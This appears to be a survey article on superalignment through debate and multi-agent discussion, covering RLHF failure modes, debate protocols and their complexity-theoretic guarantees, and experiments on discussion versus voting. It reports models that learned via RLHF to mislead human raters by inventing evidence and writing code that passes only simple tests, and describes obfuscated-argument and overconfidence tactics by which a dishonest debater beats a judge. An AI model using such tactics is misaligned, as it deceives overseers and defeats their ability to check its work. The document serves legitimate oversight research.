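# Superalignment through collaborating and competing AI agents: proposals and evidence

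## The supervision problem and the proposal to use many agents

Superalignment is the problem of aligning AI systems that are more capable than the people who supervise them. Aligning a system means getting it to do what its developers and users intend, and the usual methods depend on a supervisor who can tell good work from bad. Some proposals try to make up for a weak supervisor by using several AI agents instead of one. The agents have different specialisations or opposed roles, and they cooperate or compete under fixed rules, in the hope that their exchanges expose errors the supervisor would have missed alone.

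The word "superalignment" comes from OpenAI, which announced a new research team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, were to lead the team. They had 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far, and four years to solve the core technical problems, a deadline Leike put at mid-2027 in AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it at very large scale. It collapsed well before the deadline, as Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* recounts, and Leike now leads the Alignment Science team at OpenAI's rival Anthropic. He remains optimistic, but he has conceded that researchers are still working "on easy mode", since today's models aren't really superhuman yet.

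The team's premise, which outlasted the team, was that humans will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so training methods that rely on human supervision should stop working at some point. This failure has already appeared on a small scale.

### How training on feedback goes wrong

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and then adjust the first model so that its answers score highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities in this process:

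- R\*, the true quality of the answer, for instance whether a program works
- R_human, the rating that a person with limited time gives it
- R_train, the automatic score that stands in for that person during training

Training increases R_train, which is useful as long as R_train follows R_human and R_human follows R\*. In *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) give two reasons why R_human stops following R\* for very capable systems. The tasks become so complex that even experts cannot label them reliably, and the model becomes so capable that experts cannot find the flaws in its answers or tell which of two answers is better.

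Systematic mistakes in the labels are worse than random ones, which tend to average out with enough data. If raters consistently prefer confident prose, training produces confident prose, whether or not the content improves. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the reward by exploiting errors in how it is measured, without doing the task better.

Wen and colleagues looked for the effect under ordinary training conditions, without deliberately encouraging deception. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on human judgments of this task and one on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, they rewarded any solution that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that human checkers mostly write simple tests. For each dataset,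 people then judged 250 outputs from before training and 250 from after, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

| Setup | Change in human approval | Share of human verdicts that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
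| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three setups. In the first, people answered questions with two possible answers wrongly more often than correctly, which is worse than random guessing. The question-answering models learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence. The programming model wrote less readable code that passed the checkers' own tests but failed on harder inputs.

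These raters were weak because they had little time. Most of them could presumably have found the errors in a few hours, and the models had only about 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It is therefore debatable how well the experiment represents superhuman AI. But it does show that ordinary training with a flawed rater can produce a deceptive model without anyone intending it.

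In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model's verdict replaces a human's as the training reward. The feedback model can rate far more answers than any person, which solves the cost problem but leaves the supervision problem largely in place. Training passes the feedback model's blind spots on to the next model, and models tend to rate their own output too highly. A feedback model weaker than the one in training faces the same difficulty as a human rater, while a stronger one would first have to be aligned itself.

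### Scalable oversight and the many-agent proposal

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker supervisor give reliable feedback on work it could not evaluate unaided. OpenAI's version was to use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems. Scalable oversight has been around since 2016, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) still lists it among the methods with unresolved problems. The paper also warns that AI agents, even with no intention of sabotage, could produce safety research that is badly wrong but passes extensive human checks.

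*The Road to Artificial SuperIntelligence*, a survey of the field by Kim, Yi and colleagues (2024), devotes one paragraph to the use of many agents, under the heading "Potential Directions". Agents with different specialisations or perspectives interact, and together they may reach solutions that none of them would reach alone. Competing agents also produce varied arguments, which can expose weaknesses in a system's alignment and suggest ways to improve it. In this proposal, the agents' exchanges are raw material for training, and the paragraph's title is accordingly about data diversity. Someone has to curate and filter the results carefully so that the process does not reinforce undesirable traits.

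The paragraph proposes a research direction and reports no experiment. It does not specify which agents should take part, under what rules, or who should do the filtering.

A follow-up fills in some of the reasoning. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization*, argue that a model which learns only from its own output drifts towards a narrow range of answers and comes to prefer its own work. Their remedy is to pool training signals from several sources, written as

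S = {(x_i, y_i^k)} ∪ {(x_i, y_i^j)},

where x_i is a task, y_i^k is the answer of AI model k, and y_i^j is the answer of person j. They read their own preliminary results as a sign that mixed sources reduce noise, although the largest model they trained had 7 billion parameters. They also repeat that filtering is essential.

The filter looks like the weak point of the proposal. Filtering well requires telling good outputs from bad, and a supervisor who could do that reliably would not have a supervision problem. Any concrete scheme therefore needs a way to filter that is easier than judging the work directly. Researchers have built three kinds of scheme, which differ mostly in how they filter outputs.

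### Three arrangements

**Cooperation towards a common answer.** Several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own until they agree or take a vote, without a separate judge. Much of the literature calls this "multi-agent debate", and the 2024 survey classes it as debate, but "multi-agent discussion" is a clearer name. The group's agreement is meant to filter out errors, which requires the models to make different mistakes. Suppose three models each answer 70% of questions correctly and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote is then right about 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784). If all three make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 70% of the time, and the extra models add confidence without improving accuracy. Models trained on similar text by similar methods may well be closer to the second case.

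Agents can cooperate to train another model by acting as its teachers. The hope is that they can divide the labour. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) starts from the observation that no single human expert can verify superhuman work from end to end, so it relies on experts who each contribute from their own field. AI teachers can likewise specialise in different kinds of example, with a rule that determines whose label to trust for each kind. Huang and colleagues sketch a variant with three roles. An attacker writes queries that probe for weaknesses, a learner answers them, and a critic explains what is wrong with the answers, while human experts supervise only a small share of cases. Either the rule that assigns teachers or the critic does the filtering. Dividing the labour brings little benefit if the teachers' specialisations overlap too much.

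**Competition before a judge.** In debate, AI agents argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who is a human or a weaker model, decides who wins. The judge is like a homeowner who hears two builders disagree about whether a wall holds up the roof and has to choose which one to believe. Each builder gains by pointing out the other's mistakes, and the rules of debate are meant to give the agents the same incentive. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the purpose as surfacing information that a weaker judge may otherwise miss.

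The usual baseline for debate is consultancy, in which one agent argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. For example, a homeowner who hears only from a builder in favor of knocking a wall through must work out alone what the builder has left out.

Kim and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, give a reason to expect debate to be easier on the judge. Write U(a) and U(b) for the true worth of two answers and Û(a) and Û(b) for the judge's estimates. A judge who hears a single consultant needs Û(a) to be close to U(a). A judge who compares two answers only needs the difference to come out about right:

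|[Û(a) − Û(b)] − [U(a) − U(b)]| < ε,

where ε is some small tolerance. If the judge overrates fluent writing by 20 points, and both debaters write fluently, the error cancels.

The judge's errors cancel only when they affect both sides equally, and a more capable debater may be better at exploiting the judge. In the same paper, Kim and colleagues ran debates on 47 questions about stories that the judge could not read. Judges were right roughly 80% of the time when the stronger model argued for the correct answer, but only 63% to 68% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. The sample is small, and the two models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o, were close in ability. Still, the result is some evidence against relying on the judge's errors to cancel out.

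### Measuring how much a method helps

Studies of all three arrangements often report performance gap recovered, or PGR, the share of the distance between a floor and a ceiling that a method covers:

PGR = (method − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For example, if an unaided judge gets 60% of questions right, a judge who knows everything relevant would get 90%, and a judge who listens to a debate gets 75%, then PGR = (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. Debate has recovered half the gap.

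A PGR is hard to interpret without its floor and ceiling, which studies choose differently. If consultancy alone would have brought the same judge to 70% and a researcher used that as the floor, PGR would drop to (75 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 0.25, even though the debate result is the same. In OpenAI's study of weak models supervising strong ones, which introduced the measure, the floor is the weak supervisor's own performance and the ceiling is what the strong model can reach, as Huang and colleagues explain. In the story questions above, a natural floor is the judge's accuracy without the story and a natural ceiling is its accuracy with the story. For GPT-4-Turbo these were 48.14% and 93.88%, and a debate between two copies of the same model brought it to 71.54%, a PGR of about 51%. That figure would not be comparable to a PGR of 51% in the weak-to-strong setting, because the floors and ceilings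 measure different things.

Measuring the ceiling also requires somebody to know the right answers. Nobody knows them for work that is truly beyond human judgement, so every PGR comes from tasks where the supervision problem is partly artificial because the experimenters hide a text, shorten the time, or pick a weaker model as judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests two more realistic substitutes. Researchers can measure how much a method improves non-experts' performance, with experts providing the correct answers, or they can use problems whose solutions appeared only after the agents' training data ends.

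## Debate before a judge: the rules and what has been proved

Experiments on oversight need tasks whose answers somebody already knows, but mathematical proofs do not. Theorists have therefore studied debate in an idealised form, with debaters who play perfectly and judges who follow a fixed procedure. Their proofs show how much debate could achieve at best and which assumptions that depends on, but they cannot establish that debate works with real models and people.

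### The rules of the game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the game when all three worked at OpenAI. It has five steps:

1. Two AI agents, Alice and Bob, receive a question.
2. Each agent states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements until they reach a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent who gave the most true and useful information.
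5. The game is zero-sum, so whatever the winner gains, the loser loses.

Alice and Bob can be two copies of one model, which improves by playing against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did at Go. Once the debates have trained the model, users can ask it for an answer without a debate.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, Bob proposes Bali, and the judge prefers Bali because it is warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge could change her mind after each of these statements, so the debate should continue, even if she feels sure, until one agent has nothing left to say that would change the verdict. By then the agents have followed a single line of argument to its end and ignored many others, such as the quality of Bali's beaches.

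The rules also have to settle some details that affect who wins:

- Order of speech: taking turns can favour one side. The agents could instead speak simultaneously, or hold two debates with the order reversed.
- Positions: the agents normally choose their own, so neither has to lie. For experiments, Irving and colleagues assigned one agent the truth and the other a falsehood, to see whether honesty wins.
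- Hidden material: a question may come with more material than the judge can read, in which case the agents show extracts. The extracts must be genuine. A debate about a coin toss is useless if nobody can reveal the coin.
- Length: besides the limit on statements, an agent who abandons one argument for another loses, and refuting a single point of the opponent's is enough to win. Without these restrictions the judge would have to follow every branch of the argument.
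- Reward: the payoff has to be zero-sum. If both agents could earn a reward for seeming honest, they could settle on a consistent set of lies.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, define the payoffs of such a game formally. With those payoffs, Alice's training objective is

max_{A ∈ 𝒜} min_{B ∈ ℬ} E_{x ∼ μ} [ V^{A,B}(x) ],

where

- x is a question, and μ is the distribution that the training questions come from
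- A and B are the strategies of Alice and Bob, and 𝒜 and ℬ are the sets of strategies they could learn
- V^{A,B}(x) is Alice's payoff, between −1 and 1, once the judge has seen the two strategies debate x (Bob's payoff is −V^{A,B}(x))
- E is the average over questions

Under this formula, Alice looks for the debating strategy that does best on average against the strongest opponent she could face. The judge's verdicts enter through V, but no term represents the truth, so Alice learns to tell the truth only if those verdicts make it the winning strategy.

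Even with an honest judge, a badly chosen V can reward dishonesty. *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's 2020 account of trials with human debaters, gives the example of a claim with a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98% and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater whose estimate turns out closer to the truth wins, the dishonest one wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore replaced wins and losses with a scoring rule that penalises overconfidence enough that 98% scores better on average.

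### Why lying should be harder than refuting a lie

The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A dispute about a long sum illustrates why this might be true.

A company's ledger has 1,000 lines, which add up to $50,000. Alice claims that the total is $50,100. The judge has no time to add up 1,000 lines, but she can do a few additions and look up one line. The debate goes like this:

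1. Alice states subtotals for lines 1–500 and lines 501–1,000. They have to add up to $50,100, or the judge will reject them immediately.
2. The true subtotals add up to $50,000, so at least one of Alice's must be wrong. Bob, who has added up the lines himself, points to the half that contains the error.
3. Alice splits that half into two quarters and gives a subtotal for each, Bob points to the wrong one, and so on.

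If Alice has put the error in line 737, the disputed part shrinks to lines 501–1,000, then 501–750, then 626–750. After ten rounds only line 737 is left. Alice needs it to read $140, but the judge looks it up and finds $40. Ten rounds are enough because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, slightly more than the number of lines.

Alice can choose where to put the extra $100, but she can't get rid of it. Each answer she gives confines the error to a smaller part of the ledger, and Bob only has to say which half is wrong. If Alice's total were correct and Bob disputed it anyway, she could give correct subtotals every time, and the judge would end up checking a correct line whichever halves Bob chose.

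The same procedure can work outside arithmetic. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe a debate about a large change to a program. The reviewing agent claims that one function returns a wrong value. The coding agent traces through the function, and the reviewer disputes one step, which depends on an external library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library the company uses. A person can check that quickly without understanding the rest of the program.

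### The PSPACE result

The ledger procedure is a special case of a general theorem. Computer scientists classify problems by the resources needed to solve them. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time procedure H that outputs yes or no, and worked out which questions H can settle with different kinds of help. In the table, q is the question, ∃x means "there is an x" and ∀y means "for every y".

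| Help for the judge | Condition for a yes | Problems it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P |
| One agent offers an answer or proof x | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| An opponent replies with y | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| The agents alternate for a polynomial number of turns | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

NP corresponds to direct judging, where one agent shows its work and the judge checks it. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most researchers believe it is far larger, although nobody has proved this.

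In the ledger example, debate extends what the judge can check because each round halves the disputed lines. A judge who checks Alice's addition directly has to read every line, so doubling the ledger doubles the judge's work. In a debate, doubling the ledger adds one round, and a billion lines take only 30 rounds. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below a very large limit. The agents halve the disputed range until one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

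The theorem states that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play produces the right answer. Optimal play and the judge are both strong assumptions. Bob has to know the correct subtotals to point to the half of a billion-line ledger that contains the error, so he must have done the billion additions or found a shortcut. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) notes that the 2018 result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues did not expect real systems to come close to this and called the complexity results analogies.

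The judge must not make mistakes. In the 1,000-line ledger, she does ten additions and one look-up. If she gets each right 99% of the time, she has about a 90% chance of getting all eleven right. A billion-line ledger requires 31 checks, which lowers the chance to about 73%. Repeating the debate would help only if her mistakes were random.

### The 2018 test on images

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that could see only a few pixels, while the two debaters saw the whole digit. One debater argued for the correct label and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time, for a total of four or six. They could choose which pixels to reveal but could not alter them.

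| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | With debate, no fixed lie | With debate, lie fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

One rule accounts for the difference between the last two columns. In the stricter version, the liar had to name a wrong digit before the first pixel was revealed and persuade the judge of that digit. In the looser version, the liar won if the judge picked any wrong digit. At least in this game, a liar who can change the story during the debate is much harder to beat.

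The lies that still succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Debaters could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit, so an honest debater could not show that a stroke of the supposed 8 was missing. Irving and colleagues suspect that this rule explains why those lies succeeded.

A search program, rather than trained models, played the debaters in this test. It tried 10,000 continuations before each move and had full access to the judge. Its play therefore approximates the perfect play that the theory assumes, but the test does not establish whether training would produce anything similar. Random pixels are also a weak baseline, because they weren't chosen by anyone with knowledge of the image. Consultancy would have been a better one. Experiments in which language models debate before weaker AI judges have long since provided better evidence about debate in language.

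### Obfuscated arguments

Bob won the ledger debate because he could find the half with the error. Now suppose each line holds the result of a calculation that takes a day to repeat, and neither debater has time to repeat more than a few. One line is wrong, but Alice doesn't know which. Bob knows from the bank balance that the total is $100 too high.

Alice states her two subtotals, and Bob can't tell which is wrong. If he guesses in every round, he has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the incorrect line. Otherwise the judge looks up a correct line and declares Alice the winner. Bob could bring up the bank balance, but it also depends on a long series of records, and Alice can answer that they must contain a mistake, though she can't say where.

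An obfuscated argument is a false argument whose flaw neither the judge nor the honest debater can feasibly locate. The standard mathematical example uses a large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but finding its factors could take longer than anyone can wait. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and asserts that each range contains no factor. To refute this, the honest debater would have to find a factor. Both debaters know that one of the assertions is false, but neither knows which.

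Barnes and Christiano don't think that this particular trick would fool a judge for long, since the two sides' arguments look so different. They were more worried by what happened when people debated physics questions. Their team had already closed several loopholes. To stop debaters from exploiting ambiguous wording, for instance, they introduced cross-examination, in which a debater can question a saved copy of the opponent that has not seen the later debate and so cannot adapt its story. Yet dishonest debaters still found a method that seemed to work for every physics question in the project:

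1. Choose a supporting claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
2. Argue that the claim is true and that your answer follows from it.
3. Repeat this many times.

Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

A judge can't reject all long arguments in which every step matters, because many honest arguments have the same form. If one step in 100 is wrong, a randomly chosen step is right 99% of the time, compared with 100% in a sound argument. Two of the honest physics arguments already had about 30 steps when less than half of the argument had been written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on an individual step, which Barnes and Christiano thought unreasonable to expect.

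Barnes and Christiano give worked examples but do not measure win rates. They also admit that the tactic's value is less clear in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater has many other ways to cause confusion. But once the honest debater has limited computing power, the PSPACE guarantee no longer holds. They estimate that debate can then be trusted only for problems in MA, a class that is roughly NP with a judge who may also use random numbers. Debate then loses most of its advantage over direct judging.

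They thought an argument would remain safe if it was either small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw or robust enough to fail only if it contained many flaws. Researchers have tried to use each kind of argument in later protocols.

### Doubly-efficient debate: write everything out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob reads it and names one step that he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the difficult version of the ledger, Alice would have to show the full calculation behind each of the 1,000 lines. Bob could then find the error by reading instead of guessing which half contains it.

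"Doubly efficient" means that the work stays manageable for both the honest debater and the judge. Suppose the full argument has T steps and a question to a human rater has length l. The honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps of computation, little more than it takes to solve the problem. The judge needs on the order of l log T steps, and the number of human judgements is constant, however long the argument is. Under these conditions the honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have long legal contracts in mind, where human raters would have to read only a small, fixed number of sentences.

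This basic version assumes people always give the same answer to the same question, but a second version allows for disagreement. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice reviews the published studies. She excludes one because of a flaw in its method, and she estimates that 75% of people would agree the flaw is clear. If Bob objects, human raters look at that study. Alice wins if the share of raters who agree the flaw is clear is close enough to 75%.

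In the 2018 game, when a process involved chance, a dishonest debater could pick a plausible outcome at every step and still end up with an extremely improbable result. In the 2023 protocol, Alice and Bob each supply a random number, and the sum of these numbers determines the outcome, so neither can control it.

The guarantee for noisy judgements is weaker. The correct side wins at least 60% of the time, although repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict can raise this. The guarantee also holds only if the argument is reasonably robust, meaning that shifting the probability of each human answer by up to one percentage point shifts the probability of the final conclusion by at most K points, for some fixed K. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the reduction in human judgements disappears once K approaches the square root of T.

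The constant is also large. The published protocol has the judge draw 192 × (150K)² × log 100 samples of human opinion on the disputed step, which is about 20 million for K = 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues evidently didn't choose these numbers for practical use, and they also wrote a computer-checked version of the proof with different constants. But anyone who wants to apply the theorem would have to reduce the number of samples a great deal.

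A more basic limitation is that Alice has to be able to write the argument out. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes that the protocol extends oversight to computations that the judge "could not feasibly perform itself", but the debaters must still perform them in a form that people can follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may not be possible, because an AI system could reach a conclusion by a short route of its own that becomes impossibly long when spelled out for people. The debaters could use the short route as a guide and spell out only the disputed parts, but that would make obfuscated arguments possible again. The debaters also have to predict human judgements very accurately, and the proof does not cover questions on which people are consistently wrong.

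This kind of efficiency may not require an opponent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used two competing agents partly because the classic theorems about checking a single untrusted agent fail when the calculation depends on a black box such as human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* nevertheless develops doubly-efficient protocols that use one agent for such calculations. If these protocols cover enough useful tasks, they will be a serious theoretical alternative to debate.

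### Prover-estimator debate: give probabilities instead of finding the flaw

The 2025 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues keeps the step-by-step narrowing of the original game but gives Bob an easier job. He no longer has to locate the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. A debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
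2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. If they imply that his previous estimate was off in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the discrepancy. If it was off in the other direction, she loses.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 start again with that claim.
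5. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

The difficult ledger from earlier has one wrong line that nobody can find. Alice divides it into ten blocks of 100 lines and claims that every block is correct. Bob knows that one of them isn't, so he gives each block a 90% chance of being correct. Alice then has to say where he is wrong. If she picks a block at random and says 90% is too low, she is right nine times in ten and gains 0.1 each time, but one time in ten she is wrong and loses 0.9. On average she gains nothing, because she knows no more than Bob about where the error is, whereas in the original game her ignorance would have won her the debate.

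The main theorem has two parts. ρ (rho) measures how fragile the argument is, d is the number of levels of subclaims, and η (eta) is a small margin of error.

- An honest prover who knows the answer to every subclaim, and whose argument is stable, can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator.
- For any prover there is an estimator who holds the average payoff to p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where p is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly.

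Wrong answers therefore lower Alice's payoff, and developers could tell from her average payoff whether training had worked. Bob can keep her payoff down without much more computing power than she has, even if she deliberately obfuscates.

An argument is stable if small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be flawed before the majority disappeared. The probability of that is at most 4ε, so ρ is 4, regardless of how many studies there are. Without a stable argument, Alice loses even if she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol then errs towards rejecting true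 claims rather than accepting false ones.

The ledger is about the worst case for this method. A single bad line makes the total wrong, so ρ equals the number of parts Alice divides a claim into. With halving, ρ is 2 and d is about 10, so a useful training signal takes on the order of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 debates. Checking lines at random would work as well. The protocol stops Alice from winning with an obfuscated sum, but it doesn't make an honest sum any easier to verify.

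The method saves much work only if q, the number of subclaims, is well above ρ. But the bound on Bob's computing power contains the factor 2^(3q), which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. This leaves a narrow range of q that is large enough to save much work and small enough to keep the bound practical. The bound is a worst case, and a trained model might need far less computing power, as Bob does when he assigns 90% to every block of the ledger, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

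The proof also shows only that a suitable strategy for Bob exists. The procedure it uses to construct that strategy requires the true answers, so nobody could run it in practice. Ordinary training would have to find an equally good strategy by other means. The guarantee holds on average over questions, so individual verdicts can still be wrong.

An earlier version of the theorem defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of one subclaim given the others, and its proof contained an error. Three researchers who have since joined as authors found the error and repaired the proof. The July 2026 revision instead defines stability using the separate probability of each subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have not yet tested the protocol on language models, and they present it as one component of a safety case for debate that still has many gaps.

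### Debate query complexity: how much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how little of a debate the judge can read and still reach the right verdict. They define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge can read, counting both the question and the debate, with the honest side still able to force a win. The debate itself can be any length.

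Their protocol is again a form of cross-examination. They represent the calculation as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates, each with two inputs. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or gives the address of one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the address, then looks up that gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates this takes

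log₂(s) + 3

queries, where log₂(s) is the length of the address in bits. In the original ledger, Alice would write down a running total after each line, and Bob would name the line where it first goes wrong. The address takes about ten bits, and the judge then compares the previous total, the line and the new total. If each of these figures counts as one query, she needs 13.

The same method can be added to any other debate. Alice writes down each step of the judge's reasoning, Bob can dispute one step, and the judge only has to check that step. This leads to the paper's main theorem, which states that the problems debate can settle with a number of queries proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with some extra fixed information for each question length. Debate can therefore settle almost everything it can settle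 in theory even if the judge reads very little.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a question one million bits long, for which they say the judge needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem is. Twenty is the minimum for any problem whose answer depends on every bit, since log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20. Their formula gives 43 if the circuit to be checked contains a trillion gates. That is still a small number, and letting the judge choose queries at random would not reduce it much. It is unclear whether any efficiently solvable problem needs many more queries than the minimum. Even proving that one needs log₂(n) + 6 queries would solve a long-standing problem about circuit size.

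In this theorem, a query means reading one bit without error. People judging a debate in ordinary language would have to understand a passage and its context, which takes longer and goes wrong more often. The theorem also returns to the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the faulty gate and obfuscated arguments cannot arise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems whether so few queries would be enough with realistic debaters, and whether debates between language models follow the same pattern.

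## Models that discuss a question and settle on a common answer

In multi-agent discussion, the models settle on an answer by agreement, without the judge who decides a debate. This would suit a weak supervisor well, since she would only have to note the agreed answer. But it helps only if that answer is much more reliable than a single model's.

### The 2023 procedure

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, described a version that later studies use as a point of comparison. It works as follows:

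1. Several copies of one language model answer a question independently.
2. Each copy receives the other copies' answers and reasoning, with an instruction to use them as advice and give an updated answer.
3. Step 2 repeats for a fixed number of rounds, by which time the copies have usually converged.

In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy of the model found the correct total of 595 gems, while another set up the wrong equation and answered 225. After reading the correct solution, the second copy accepted that there were 140 rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. In the next round, it agreed that the total was 595.

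Du and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on six tasks, usually with three copies of the model discussing each question for two rounds. They compared the results with those from a single answer, from a model that reviewed its own answer and, where answers were easy to count, from a majority vote.

| Task | One model | One model, reviewing itself | Majority vote | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
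| Arithmetic (% correct) | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| School maths (% correct) | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Chess moves (strength score) | 91.4 | 102.1 | 102.2 | 122.9 |
| Biographies (% agreement with known facts) | 66.0 | 68.3 | – | 73.8 |
| Exam questions (% correct) | 63.9 | 57.7 | – | 71.1 |
| Legal chess moves (% correct) | 29.3 | 38.8 | – | 45.2 |

These gains are now mostly of historical interest, because GPT-3.5 made mistakes in school maths that current models rarely make. Some were also uncertain at the time, because the arithmetic, school maths and exam results each come from 100 questions. Discussion's four-point lead over voting in school maths is about the size of the margin of error. For the biographies, ChatGPT itself checked each text against a list of known facts, so it missed invented claims about anything the list didn't cover.

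Models sometimes reach the correct answer after discussion even when all of them started with a wrong one. Du and colleagues also paired ChatGPT with Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and asked how long a 200 GB download takes if it has to start again after 40%. ChatGPT said 120 minutes and Bard said 100. After reading Bard's answer, ChatGPT gave the correct answer of 160. A vote between the two original answers could not have produced this, but ChatGPT might also have corrected itself on a second attempt without seeing Bard's answer. Out of 20 problems, Bard solved 11, ChatGPT 14 and the pair 17, an encouraging result from a very small sample.

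The models sometimes converged on a wrong answer and then confidently affirmed it. Du and colleagues described them as relatively "agreeable", perhaps because they were trained on human feedback. Instructions that made the models more stubborn led to longer discussions and better final answers.

### How much comes from pooling answers

Any method that collects several answers may gain accuracy from that alone. In the earlier example, a vote among three models raised accuracy from 70% to 78.4%, if their errors were independent. Five such models would reach 83.7%. The models don't need to read each other's reasoning to get these gains, so a fair test of discussion has to compare it with a vote.

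Copies of one model make partly correlated errors. They differ only because the model picks its words with some randomness, so a misconception in the model will recur in most copies. Voting makes the model's most likely answer more likely to be chosen, even when that answer is wrong. Suppose each question on a test has two possible answers, and the model has a 95% chance of answering each question correctly in one half of the test and a 45% chance in the other. A single copy would average 70%. A majority vote among three copies would raise accuracy on the easier half to 99.3% but lower it on the harder half to 42.5%, for an average of only 70.9%.

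Du and colleagues compared discussion with voting on slightly unequal terms. The vote pooled three answers, while the discussion produced at least six, because each copy of the model answered again after reading the others' answers.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, measured the two effects separately. They gave five copies of a small model questions from seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school maths, medicine, formal logic, two kinds of everyday reasoning, and which chatbot answers people prefer. They took a vote before discussion and another after two, three or five rounds. The table shows average accuracy for two models.

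| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Every agent reads all the others, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Every agent reads all the others, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
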